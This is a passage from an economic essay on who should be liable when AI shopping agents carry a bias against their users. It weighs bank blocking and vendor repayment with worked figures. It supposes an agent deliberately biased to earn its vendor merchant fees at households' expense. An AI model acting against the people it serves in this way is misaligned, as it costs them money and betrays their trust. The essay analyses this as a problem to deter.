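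Payment firms could bear the loss instead. A bank with 5 percent of the biased agent's users would value the study at $300,000 and could easily pay for it. But the bank can't repair the agent, and it may see what the agent spent but not what the customer asked for. Its easiest response would be to block agents altogether. Major banks are already moving to do so, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Blocking an agent that diverged on 0.3 percent of orders would stop 997 good purchases for every three bad ones.

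Making the vendor liable is also not enough if the vendor repays only the owners who complain. Suppose the bias is deliberate, and the vendor earns $2 in merchants' fees for each household, which loses $6. The fees total $20 million a year. If 1 percent of households notice and claim their $6, the vendor repays $600,000 and keeps $19.4 million. If it had to repay every household, including those that never complained, it would owe $60 million. The bias would then lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above one in three, but somebody would still have to do the study to discover it.
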